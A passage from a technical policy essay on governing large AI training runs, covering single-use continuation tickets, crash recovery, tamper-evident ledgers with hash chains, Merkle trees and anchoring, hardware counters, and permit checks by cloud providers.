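Some recovery methods never reload a checkpoint from storage. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that replaces a failed machine while the rest of the job stays in place. For a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 64 machines, it recovered in about 30 seconds, while an ordinary restart took 150 seconds plus the time to repeat lost work. A gate that acts only when a program loads a checkpoint would not detect the replacement, so the count of FLOP used would have to come from the running job.

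### A crash just after the ticket is consumed

The difficult case is a crash before the job has reported any progress on its new ticket.

1. The job loads the checkpoint named in ticket 8.
2. The gate marks ticket 8 as consumed, and the record confirms the change.
3. A machine loses power.
4. The scheduler restarts the job, which presents ticket 8 again.
5. The gate finds the ticket consumed, with no later checkpoint in the record.

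The record is the same whether the job did nothing, trained for 50 minutes before its first hourly report, or is still running somewhere without a connection. Marking the ticket after the first update would be worse for the same reason as with the permit.

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) tests this failure in a system that gives AI agents single-use passes for actions such as writing a file. Wang killed a process after the database had recorded a pass as used but before the agent had sent its request. The gate correctly refused the retry. The test program then recovered by sending the saved original request without asking for a second admission, but it had to do so within the pass's five-minute lifetime. A training ticket would need a longer lifetime, because loading the checkpoint alone took more than three minutes in ByteDance's large job.

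With hourly reports, a crash in the first hour of any of the example run's 20 tickets would leave this doubt. If the run crashes 55 times, two or three crashes should fall in those 20 hours. There are three main remedies.

**Reissue.** The operator reports the crash, and the issuer cancels ticket 8 and signs a replacement. If a person has to approve this and takes an hour, 1,024 chips sit idle in the meantime. If the crash happens on a Friday night and nobody answers for 60 hours, the delay wastes 61,000 chip-hours, or 14% of the whole run. An automatic reply would add little delay by comparison, because a restart on Meta's clusters already takes 5 to 20 minutes. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, notes that the communication software waits ten minutes by default before it gives up on an unresponsive machine. But if the reply is automatic, nobody investigates the report, and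 the issuer has only the operator's word that no training took place. Zhu and Wang describe a similar difficulty with refunds. An agent that returns a purchase gets its money back but may still hold the credential it bought. Likewise, giving an operator its FLOP back does not delete a checkpoint it may have saved.

**Retry under the same identity.** The gate lets a job try again if it presents the same ticket, checkpoint, configuration and data order. This takes milliseconds and needs no help from the issuer. Payment services use the same technique to return the first result of a repeated request without paying twice. Chips can't return the first result this way, so a second attempt uses compute again. It produces the same weights as the first if the training software is fully deterministic. But an operator can get two different models from one ticket by changing the data between attempts.

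The issuer grants a small reserve of extra compute in advance, such as the 3 × 10²² FLOP between the plan and the permit's ceiling. An honest operator then loses no time, but a dishonest one could use the reserve for something else. A reserve of that size is enough to train a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

A sensible scheme would probably combine these, allowing retries by default, deducting repeated work from the reserve, and involving a person only when the reserve runs low.

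### Experiments with AI agents

Several research groups have recently tested single-use permissions with durable records. They built these systems for AI agents' actions, such as payments and file uploads, rather than for training runs, but the bookkeeping is similar enough to be informative.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, studied what agents do when they cannot tell whether an action succeeded. They ran 10,152 trials, testing three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds. In 39.8% of trials, the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when a confirmation went missing and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

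A system that tracked only token numbers rejected every used token but issued a fresh one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a durable record of the approved action, the user's confirmation and the number of uses allowed, and returns the existing entry when a request is repeated. CapLease blocked every repeat, and so did an ordinary server with the same record and a simpler token. The protection therefore comes much more from the record than from the token's design.

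An issuer of training tickets could easily repeat the first system's mistake by signing a replacement after every reported crash and recording only serial numbers. Each ticket would work only once, but the operator could train the same stretch many times. The issuer needs to record that ticket 8 and all its replacements together allow one continuation from one checkpoint.

Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted processes in 12,000 tests covering twelve points of failure. No permission exceeded its limit, and duplicate actions occurred only when the receiving service could not recognize repeats. A training cluster resembles such a service, so these results support the record-keeping more than they support retries.

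*Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (Ma and Wu, 2026) comes closer to training, but only simulates it. In its testbed, agents manage the training of a shirt-folding robot model within a fixed compute budget. Ma and Wu injected crashes at 24 points in each of ten simulated runs. The system recovered the correct result after all 240 crashes, but in 30 cases it repeated a call to the planning program. Ma and Wu point out that such a ledger cannot limit physical work that went unrecorded because of a power failure. In the example run, an hour of unreported training amounts to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so more frequent reports would reduce the uncertainty.

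Designers can easily leave out the record of which permissions have been used. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a prototype for financial-market agents in which receipts tie each approval to an exact action. The same receipt can still be used repeatedly because the prototype lacks the "atomic spent-receipt ledger" needed to prevent reuse.

### The same ticket at two sites

Wang had eight processes present one pass to the same database at once, and the gate admitted exactly one. Wang ran this test only once, but a correctly built database should produce this result. The guarantee covers only a single database, and Wang notes that two regional databases can each accept a copy of the same pass.

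Suppose an operator has clusters in Oregon and Finland, each with its own record of used tickets, and copies the checkpoint and ticket 8 to both. Each record shows the ticket as unused, so both clusters continue the run. Together they perform 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, twice what the ticket allows.

One solution is for the ticket to name a single cluster by its public key, so that the gate in Finland refuses a ticket issued for Oregon. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a comparable rule. An agent with a ticket for an action in a graphical interface cannot use it to take the same action on the command line. Trying to do so cancels the ticket, and the agent has to apply for another. An operator moving a run from Oregon to Finland would likewise give up its ticket and get a new one. The issuer would need confirmation from Oregon's record that the old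 ticket was void before signing the new one.

Alternatively, all sites could share one record, perhaps on the issuer's servers. The extra delay is a fraction of a second, but a site that loses its connection cannot open a new ticket until it reconnects.

Both solutions apply only to clusters that have a gate, because a cluster without one can load the copied checkpoint and continue without a ticket. An operator that keeps its own record could also restore an earlier version of that record and reuse a ticket at the same site.

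### Review between tickets

With 20 tickets, the issuer has 19 chances during the run to ask for something before training continues. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers evaluate the model at checkpoints and compare the results with the forecasts in their application. If the results fall outside an agreed range, the developer has to revise its later forecasts. An issuer could withhold the next ticket until it receives the revised forecasts.

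Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason to review models this early. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo would prefer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, a role it is moving into itself. Tickets would give such evaluators a named checkpoint and a deadline. Tickets would not reveal other things that concern Apollo, such as whether a company monitors all its internal uses of a model.

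A review also needs something to measure, and one option is pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before any later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on this loss. Labs would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss would be convenient for tickets because the training program already computes it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so tickets for that stage would need a different test.

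The main objection to such reviews is that they leave expensive chips idle. If each of the 19 reviews took a day, the cluster would lose 467,000 chip-hours, more than the 442,000 that the run needs. With one-hour reviews, it would lose about 4% of what the run needs. The loss is smaller on a shared cluster, where other jobs can use the chips, but those jobs have to give up the chips when the large one returns. At Meta, the job that restarted 35 times interrupted other jobs 548 times.

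The reviews could instead take place while training continues, as the Agaram evaluations did. The issuer's server would sign ticket 9 as soon as it received the hash of the newest checkpoint, provided that the previous checkpoint had passed its evaluation. Evaluators would have 21.6 hours for each checkpoint, and the chips would sit idle for only seconds. However, a model that failed its evaluation would already have trained for one more ticket, so the issuer would have to decide in advance whether the developer must delete the weights from that extra training. Reviewing during training would also take some engineering. In *Interactive Training 2* (2026), a system for adjusting runs in progress, the training loop waits while a language model makes a decision, and the system cannot yet handle an answer that arrives after training has moved on.

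Some recent proposals would delay the use of a model but not its training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and then wait, initially for 10 days, before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety tests. It rejects also blocking the next stage of training, because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing and better training methods would accumulate during the wait. The first objection has little force against tickets, because the FLOP allowance determines when a checkpoint is due. The second applies to tickets as it does to any pause in training.

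Long waits between tickets would be impractical. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model for internal AI research, and that the company has committed to 14 days. Nineteen waits of 14 days would add 266 days to an 18-day run. Reviews between tickets therefore have to be short or run in parallel, which limits them to tests that evaluators can finish in about a day.

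### Guarantees for each type of operator

Tickets protect a cooperative operator from several plausible mistakes. An engineer cannot accidentally resume from last week's checkpoint, and two engineers cannot unknowingly continue the same run on one cluster. A run that has used its allowance stops at the next ticket, even if no one has noticed that the allowance is gone.

A covert operator has to keep its account consistent across 20 tickets, and an inspector could later ask to see any hash it files. But the operator can lie about crashes to get a second attempt. The issuer would struggle to detect this from the number of restarts alone, since an honest run might restart 6 times or 40. The operator can also continue from a copy on a cluster that the issuer doesn't know about, and the chain of tickets wouldn't show it.

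Like the launch permit, tickets constrain a hostile operator only if someone else controls the gate and the machines. An operator that turns hostile partway through can then train on those machines only until the current ticket runs out, which takes at most 21.6 hours. It keeps any checkpoints it has already copied elsewhere.

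## The local append-only ledger and what it proves

Each time the gate uses a permit or ticket, it adds an entry to the ledger, and a hash links that entry to the one before. The ledger should reveal a rollback, in which the operator restores an older record so that a used ticket appears unused.

An inspector who reads the ledger wants to know whether anyone has altered it, whether it lists everything that happened, and whether its entries are true. Each question needs its own evidence. The ledger is good evidence that no one has altered it, but much weaker evidence that it is complete, and almost none that its entries are true.

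### A hash chain for the example run

A hash chain gives the ledger a fingerprint that depends on every entry so far. If H is a hash function, the fingerprint after entry t is

h_t = H(h_(t−1), entry_t),

where h_0 is a fixed starting value. Real ledgers commonly use a function called SHA-256, whose output has 64 hexadecimal digits. A toy function makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Write each entry as a number, multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the entry, and keep the last four digits. This offers no security, because anyone can work out an entry that produces a chosen result.

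The table applies the toy function to a shortened ledger for the example run, starting from h_0 = 0. FLOP are in units of 10²⁰. In the last column, someone has changed the number of the job that consumed the permit from 41 to 42.

| t | Entry | As a number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permit issued, ceiling 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6600 | 6600 | 6600 |
| 2 | Permit consumed by job 41 | 41 | 4641 | 4642 |
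| 3 | Ticket 1 consumed | 1 | 3872 | 3903 |
| 4 | Checkpoint saved after 3.15 × 10²² FLOP | 315 | 0347 | 1308 |
| 5 | Run closed after 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6300 | 7057 | 6848 |

The second fingerprint, for example, is 31 × 6600 + 41 = 204,641, which shortens to 4641. Changing entry 2 changes every fingerprint from that entry on. An inspector who wrote down 7057 when the run closed will get 6848 after the change and know that something is wrong.

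Inspectors who have not kept their own fingerprint of the ledger can only check that the ledger is internally consistent. This check catches a careless edit, but an operator can get around it in two ways.

It can delete the latest entries. Without entry 5, the ledger ends at 0347 and every remaining link is correct. Deleting entries 2 to 5 makes the permit look unused. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening AI-assisted genome designs, explains that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a ledger with its latest entries deleted looks the same as one that never had them.

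The operator can also rebuild the chain by changing job 41 to job 42 and recalculating everything after it. The new ledger ends at 6848 and is just as consistent as the old one. Rebuilding is quick. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on a recorder for AI agents' activity, found that recomputing the root hash of a log with a million entries took about 1.4 seconds. The example run would produce only about 450 entries, most of them for hourly checkpoints.

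Signatures help a little, because the operator cannot forge entry 1, which the issuer signs. But the gate writes the other entries on the operator's own machines. *BioFirewall* can also compute its chain with a secret key, which exposes changes made by someone who can write to the storage but does not have the key. That might catch a rogue database administrator, but not an operator that holds the key.

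### Merkle trees

To prove from a hash chain that the ledger contains entry 3, the operator has to hand over every entry between it and a fingerprint the inspector already trusts. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter and keeps the other entries private. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree used in public logs of web certificates. Each entry gets its own hash, L = H(0, entry), and the tree then combines hashes in pairs. For the five entries above:

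- A = H(1, L₁, L₂)
- B = H(1, L₃, L₄)
- C = H(1, A, B)
- root = H(1, C, L₅)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off an internal hash as an entry. The root serves as the ledger's fingerprint.

An inclusion proof for entry 3 consists of L₄, A and L₅. The inspector hashes the entry to get L₃, then calculates B, C and the root. If the result matches the root the inspector already holds, the entry is in the ledger. The proof needs at most nine hashes (288 bytes) for 450 entries and 31 hashes for two billion.

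A consistency proof shows that the ledger has only grown. An inspector who saved C when the ledger had four entries needs only L₅ to check the five-entry version, because hashing C and L₅ together must give the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, it would have no practical way to find an L₅ that worked.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that older NovaFabric logs duplicated the last hash in any tree level with an odd number of hashes. Under that rule, a three-entry ledger ending in "ticket 1 consumed" has the same root as a four-entry ledger with that line twice, so nobody can tell from the root alone whether the operator used the ticket once or twice. New NovaFabric logs use the certificate logs' rule, and NovaFabric's verifier requires the ledger's size along with the root.

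### Public logs for web certificates

A web certificate links a site to its public key. If a certificate authority issues one to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and site owners watch the logs for any they did not request. The logs make wrongful certificates discoverable but do not prevent them. A log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and browsers can reject certificates that lack one.

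Permits could work the same way. If gates accepted only permits timestamped by a public log, an issuer could not secretly approve runs for a favoured company. This would add a check on the issuer, whose honesty the rest of the scheme assumes.

The certificate logs show that the method works at a very large scale. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that many of them hold more than two billion certificates, and that five organizations record most of the world's certificates. It also describes constant trouble with databases and storage, and failures bad enough to force a log's retirement. Logs also close for ordinary reasons. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, planned to shut down its logs in the older format on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). An inspector might need a training record many years after the run,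 so someone would have to preserve it when a log closes.

### Showing different ledgers to different readers

Suppose an operator trains models in two countries and keeps a separate ledger for each, listing only the runs in that country. It shows each regulator the ledger for the regulator's own country. Every inclusion and consistency proof will succeed for both ledgers as long as the operator never switches which ledger it shows to a regulator.

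Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The problem remains in messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, which use similar logs to reveal when someone has substituted a user's encryption key. Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul observe in *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (2026) that current systems leave detection to a small set of outside auditors.

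The regulators would discover the deception if they compared roots, and witnesses can do this for them. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes, a witness signs a log's new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root the witness signed. Custodians already hold 15 small devices built for this purpose.

Readers can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses. If a root needs signatures from q of 15 witnesses, any two accepted roots share at least 2q − 15 of them. With q = 8, the overlap could be a single witness, and if that witness is dishonest, the operator can get two conflicting ledgers signed. With q = 11, at least seven witnesses would have to sign both, but the log would stop if five were offline. Witnesses also need to be independent, but according to transparency.dev, one organization, TrustFabric, is responsible for all 15 devices.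 Witnesses do not check what the entries say.

### Anchoring and its interval

Anchoring means giving the ledger's latest fingerprint to an outside party for safekeeping. After that, the operator cannot change or delete the entries the fingerprint covers without causing a mismatch with the outside copy. A SHA-256 fingerprint is only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the run.

In *CATP*, a system that records whether AI agents had permission for their actions, Zhou (2026) tested whether a fingerprint stored outside the ledger would reveal that entries had been cut from the end. The chain had 600 entries, and the fingerprint was taken at entry 400. It revealed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550, because entries 551 to 600 were added after the fingerprint was taken.

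The outside party has to be independent of the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors agents' audit trails on a blockchain, makes this point about Amazon's cloud service, AWS. AWS provides digests that let customers check their activity logs, but the check relies on trusting AWS, so it doesn't help if AWS is a party to the dispute.

If the example run anchors its ledger every 24 hours, the training done between anchors amounts to

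4.05 × 10¹⁷ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Just before each anchor, the operator could still rewrite the records for that much training, about 5.6% of the run. Hourly anchoring would reduce this to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

These figures assume that every anchor arrives. Zhou notes that the exposed part of a ledger begins at the last published fingerprint, whatever the planned interval. If publishing fails on a Friday evening and nobody fixes it for 60 hours, the exposed records cover 8.7 × 10²² FLOP.

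*CATP* lets an action proceed even when anchoring fails. An issuer of training tickets could be stricter and refuse a ticket unless the request includes the ledger's latest fingerprint as an anchor. This would add almost no work, because the operator already has to send a checkpoint hash about every 21.6 hours and could put the fingerprint in the same message.

Several existing systems support anchoring but do not carry it out. *BioFirewall* has a hook for publishing fingerprints, but its makers run no outside store. *CATP* prepares anchor files and leaves publication to the user. NovaFabric's ledger writes only a local anchor, so Seyedkazemi Ardebili says it "proves internal consistency, not independent witness". *aiAuthZ* puts the log of agents' permissions on a separate machine that the agents cannot access, but Kodathala (2026) warns that a privileged user could still rewrite the whole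 database undetected unless someone outside holds its latest fingerprint. Finding an outside party to store and check the fingerprints is probably harder than the cryptography, which is simple.

### Counters that can only increase

An anchor reveals a rollback only when someone compares the ledger with it. A counter in secure hardware can stop a rollback as soon as the gate restarts. Software can increase the counter but cannot lower or reset it. The gate raises the counter by one for each new entry and stores the new value in the ledger. Suppose entry 12 records that ticket 8 was used. If the operator restores a copy with only 11 entries, the gate reads 11 from the ledger and 12 from the hardware, and stays closed.

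Numbering alone does not protect the entries' contents, because an operator that can sign entries could replace one with another that has the same number. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) suggests periodically storing a hash of the data with the counter, which would expose the substitution.

Hardware counters tend to be slow and to wear out with use. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports both problems in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside some processors, where counters allow at most 20 increases per second. *CRISP* (2024) found similar problems with security chips called TPMs and chose a counter in flash storage, which is faster and lasts longer. The example run would need only about 450 increases in 18 days, while counting each of its 375,000 training steps would wear out a counter much sooner.

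Crashes are harder to handle. If the ledger's server fails after raising the hardware counter to 13 but before saving entry 13, the ledger still ends at 12. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that the program cannot distinguish this from a rollback. The system in *Trust Management as a Service* treats every crash as an attack and will not restart. Other designs save the intended change first and repeat it after a crash, which works only for operations that always give the same result. Marking ticket 8 as used is such an operation, so a ticket ledger could probably recover automatically.

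The counter is also tied to one machine, so moving the ledger to a new server requires a trusted party, perhaps the issuer, to confirm the transfer. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a method that moves the counter's value along with the program's state and shuts the program down if the value does not load correctly on the new machine.

A hostile operator could simply remove the comparison from the gate's code, so the gate has to run in protected hardware as well.

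### Missing entries

Honest operators can also lose entries. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether AI agents may take particular actions. The service saves each decision in a hash chain before answering, and returns an error if the save fails. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with about 156,000 requests, while a separate program compared every answer with the chain and found a record for each one.

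For comparison, Shaw changed a database setting to let it report an entry as saved before the entry reached the disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and the chain still passed verification every time. With the same setting, a crash could erase a training gate's "consumed" entry after training had begun.

The faults also left records of decisions that may never have been carried out. In 287 cases the chain contained a decision that the client never received, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's deadline. Shaw concludes that an entry in the chain shows that a decision was made, not that it was carried out. Similarly, the entry "ticket 8 consumed" does not prove that any training followed. Saving each decision before sending it limited one customer to about 58 decisions per second, far more than a training gate would need.

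The issuer can detect some missing entries because it knows which permits and tickets it has signed. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026), a draft internet standard, would add a further check by comparing each authorized request with the one actually sent. It calls the record of the sent request a closure record and requires auditors to confirm that every authorized request has one. The closure record also contains hashes of the reply and of what the user received.

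A version for training runs could pair each permit with a closure record containing the hash of the final checkpoint. A permit without a closure record would stand out, but a run whose last entries were missing would appear to be still in progress until its deadline passed. Munoz accepts that auditors cannot detect unrecorded events, and recommends independent witnesses to guard against operators that show different logs to different readers. The draft also lets the issuer keep the log. The draft's first version expired on 15 November 2026.

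The ledger can be complete only for actions that pass through the gate. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes this problem in a ledger of content licences. An AI company could fetch an article under a valid licence and also copy the text into a separate training system. The ledger would show the licensed fetch but not the copy, just as a training ledger would not show a run on a cluster without a gate. *Aegon* relies on contracts, audits and penalties to deter such copying, much as the payment-card industry does.

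### False entries

An entry that was false when the operator wrote it passes every test for alteration. If the operator trains on a different data set but records the approved one, the hash chain will preserve the false statement, and anchoring will prove only that the entry existed by a certain date.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose a ledger specifically for training, to help set data prices. The ledger begins with hashes of the data list and the initial weights. Each later entry gives the step number, the documents in the batch, the model's test results and a hash of the new weights. An auditor recomputes the data hash, recalculates the chain, compares the first and last weights with the expected ones, and checks that the reported results agree with the entries.

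The paper states that these checks do not establish that the training was carried out correctly. An operator could list licensed documents and train on others. The experiments are small, using a simple classifier and 12 training examples per subject. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the ledger for the example run would have to list 1.5 billion documents. The data tree duplicates the last hash at levels with an odd number of hashes, as older NovaFabric logs did, so repeating the final document may leave the root unchanged.

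Some false entries are accidents. Zhou found that one part of *CATP* joined the pieces of a command with spaces before hashing it, so different commands could produce the same hash. The same error in a training gate that rewrites configurations into a standard layout could make two data folders called "web" and "books" indistinguishable from one called "web books". Zhou also created validly signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they cited. The verifier accepted five kinds of contradiction until Zhou added the missing comparisons.

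An inspector needs evidence from outside the ledger to test whether an entry is true, for instance from repeating part of the training. Alternatively, a platform such as the one in *AIBoMGen* can itself run the training and sign the record. Engineers cannot run their own code on the platform, which makes it much harder for them to falsify the record.

Producing a record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job in tests on a single machine. This was about 3% of the training time for a 13-second job and 0.2% for a 231-second one. Hashing the files of a large run would take longer, but recording would still take a negligible share of the training time.

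*AIBoMGen* does not detect valid data that someone has deliberately poisoned. An attacker who stole the signing key could forge records, and whoever runs the platform could sign a false one. The paper leaves linking the records of related jobs for future work, so deleting a whole record would probably leave no visible gap. It suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back a version on cloud infrastructure.

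## Cloud providers as the holders of the gate

Many AI developers rent the machines they train on from a cloud provider. The provider is then the operator, and the developer cannot change the software that assigns machines or keep a machine running once the provider has switched it off.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and governments, much as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. The paper gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of their claims. As enforcers, they refuse or withdraw access.

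A permit check is a form of enforcement, but it also depends on the other roles. A provider cannot match a permit to a customer it has not identified, and a thief with a stolen checkpoint could continue the run in a data centre that does not require a ticket. Heim and colleagues think that good security practice by both provider and customer protects against most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers.

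### How a provider can already refuse a job

Providers know their customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, though customers can fake much of this. Only a few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so Heim and colleagues suggest vetting them as banks vet high-risk clients, for example by commissioning reports on who ultimately owns the company. US export rules already require some vetting. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that, under a January 2026 rule, importers of certain chips in China must screen the customers who use them remotely.

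Cloud accounts also usually have a quota, which limits how many machines of each type the customer can rent until the provider agrees to raise it. A customer can rent a few machines on demand and pay by the second or hour, but a large cluster normally needs a reservation lasting days or months. The provider can refuse at each of these steps.

If the provider also manages the job queue, it can add an admission rule for each job, as Kueue allows. But some customers rent bare machines and install their own scheduler, so the provider's last chance to refuse before any of their code runs is when it assigns the machines.

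### A permit check at allocation

Suppose the developer in the example rents its 1,024 chips. The check could work as follows.

1. The developer asks for the chips for 18 days and submits its permit.
2. The provider verifies the signature and expiry date, and confirms that the permit names this customer, this cluster and this number of chips.
3. The issuer's record changes the permit from "unused" to "reserved", or the provider refuses the request.
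4. The provider sets the machines aside, the record marks the permit as consumed, and only then does the customer receive the credentials to log in.

Heim and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the provider asks for proof that the developer has notified the government or obtained approval. They do not say that the approval would be used up. Without a shared record, a customer could show the same approval to two providers.

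When allocating chips, the provider cannot check the permit's hashes of the code, configuration and data because it does not read customers' files. It can limit the run's size only roughly because it bills for chip-hours, not operations. At 40% efficiency, the permit's ceiling of 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP corresponds to 463,000 chip-hours. A customer that reached 50% efficiency could perform 8.25 × 10²³ FLOP in the same time. To guarantee the ceiling at any efficiency, the provider would have to stop the run after 185,000 chip-hours, less than half of what an honest run at 40% efficiency needs. Readings from the chips' built-in counters would let the provider limit the run more precisely.

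Allocation suits tickets better. The provider could lease the machines for one ticket at a time, which in the example means 21.6 hours, or about 22,100 chip-hours. If the job crashed, the customer could restart it within the lease without asking anyone. If the issuer withheld the next ticket, the provider would take the machines back. However, the provider could not tell from the lease which checkpoint the customer had loaded.

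The provider also has to decide which reservations need a permit, and it cannot rely on customers to say when they are training. One option is to require everyone who rents a cluster above a certain size to either show a permit or declare another use, and then to compare the declaration with the machines' activity. A provider could put this in its terms of service even where no law requires it.

### What providers can learn without reading customer data

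Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several. They found that providers already collect much relevant information for billing and maintenance.

| Information | What it shows | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Much of it |
| Chips assigned and hours billed | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly, if at all |
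| Power use and network traffic in the cluster | Whether the machines are working together | To some extent, probably by running more slowly |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory (only some providers collect this) | Roughly how much computing took place, and of what kind | To some extent, probably by running more slowly |
| Code, data and training settings | What the customer is training | Providers do not normally see these |

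The provider can calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation from the bill alone. In the example, 442,000 chip-hours at the full 989 teraFLOP per second come to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The customer used only 6.3 × 10²³, but the provider can be sure that no run on those chips exceeded the higher figure, at least at the numerical precision that the 989 figure assumes.

By the same arithmetic, a provider would have only a short list of customers to look at. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. The chip speed used here gives a figure nearer 38,000, but few customers would use even that many.

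Usage data cannot show which data set a customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Protected hardware could let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated this for real training workloads.

### Recognizing training from usage data

A provider that receives a declaration of "not training" needs a way to test it. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) provide the best-known evidence that this is possible. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, they classified jobs on an MIT supercomputer with more than 95% accuracy, using seven measurements from each chip, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. They divided each job's measurements into equal time windows, took the average or the spread within each window, and gave the results to standard machine-learning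 classifiers.

The data came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers ran and labelled 3,430 jobs themselves, using 26 variants of ten well-known neural networks.

Ansari cites the 95% figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment tested whether a classifier could identify which network a job was training. Every labelled job was an AI training job, so the experiment didn't test whether the classifier could tell training apart from a weather simulation or from a finished model answering users' questions, though that may well be an easier task.

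The figure may also be a little high. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 histories, which Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided at random between training and testing. Histories from the same job could then have ended up in both sets, and the classifier would have been tested on jobs that were partly in its training data.

The supercomputer's GPU section was also small, with 448 chips of an older model, fewer than half as many as the example run used. Heim and colleagues add that real customers' software varies much more than the researchers' did, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs a year and ten of them needed permits, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 of the other 990.

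For a gate, it matters how early a job can be classified. The better of two standard methods that Tang and colleagues tried was right 83% of the time when it used only the first minute of a job, and 93% when it used a minute from the middle. They suspect that loading data looks much the same whatever network is being trained. Classification therefore can't replace a check at allocation, but it could expose a false declaration early in an 18-day run.

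All these results come from jobs that nobody was trying to disguise. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no systematic test against deliberate evasion and judged classification ready to deploy only where customers cooperate.

### Runs divided among accounts or providers

A customer might also split a large run among several accounts or providers so that each part looks too small to need permission. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could detect this. They had no data set and did not measure accuracy, so their conclusion depends on their assumptions. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, that these providers verify identities and report large jobs to each other or a central body, and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months.

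The method has two stages. The first compares each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three thresholds. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three, and as potentially training if it exceeds only one or two. The second stage adds up a customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data. If their combined operations or speed are too high, someone inspects the customer.

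Speed is included because a developer cannot wait forever. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a minimum of three years, the threshold would be

10²⁶ / (3 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

or about 2.6 times the speed of the example cluster. A customer whose combined jobs stayed below this would need more than three years, by which time Seferis and Fist expect other developers to have moved well ahead.

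Seferis and Fist also argue that disguising a training run can only add activity. Extra traffic may make training look like something else, but it cannot reduce the number of operations the training needs. This seems right, and it is a good reason to rely more on totals than on patterns. Relying on totals would cause false alarms, because an honest company with many medium-sized jobs would also exceed the combined threshold. Seferis and Fist accept this because so few customers operate at that scale.

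The method's weaker part is identifying customers. It adds up jobs by identity, so its reliability depends on how well providers know who owns whom. Seferis and Fist point out that it would also fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently and exchange very little data. They considered this unproven for large models, citing experiments with four servers and at most a billion parameters. The *Agora* run shows that training over the internet has since grown, although it remains far smaller than the leading runs.

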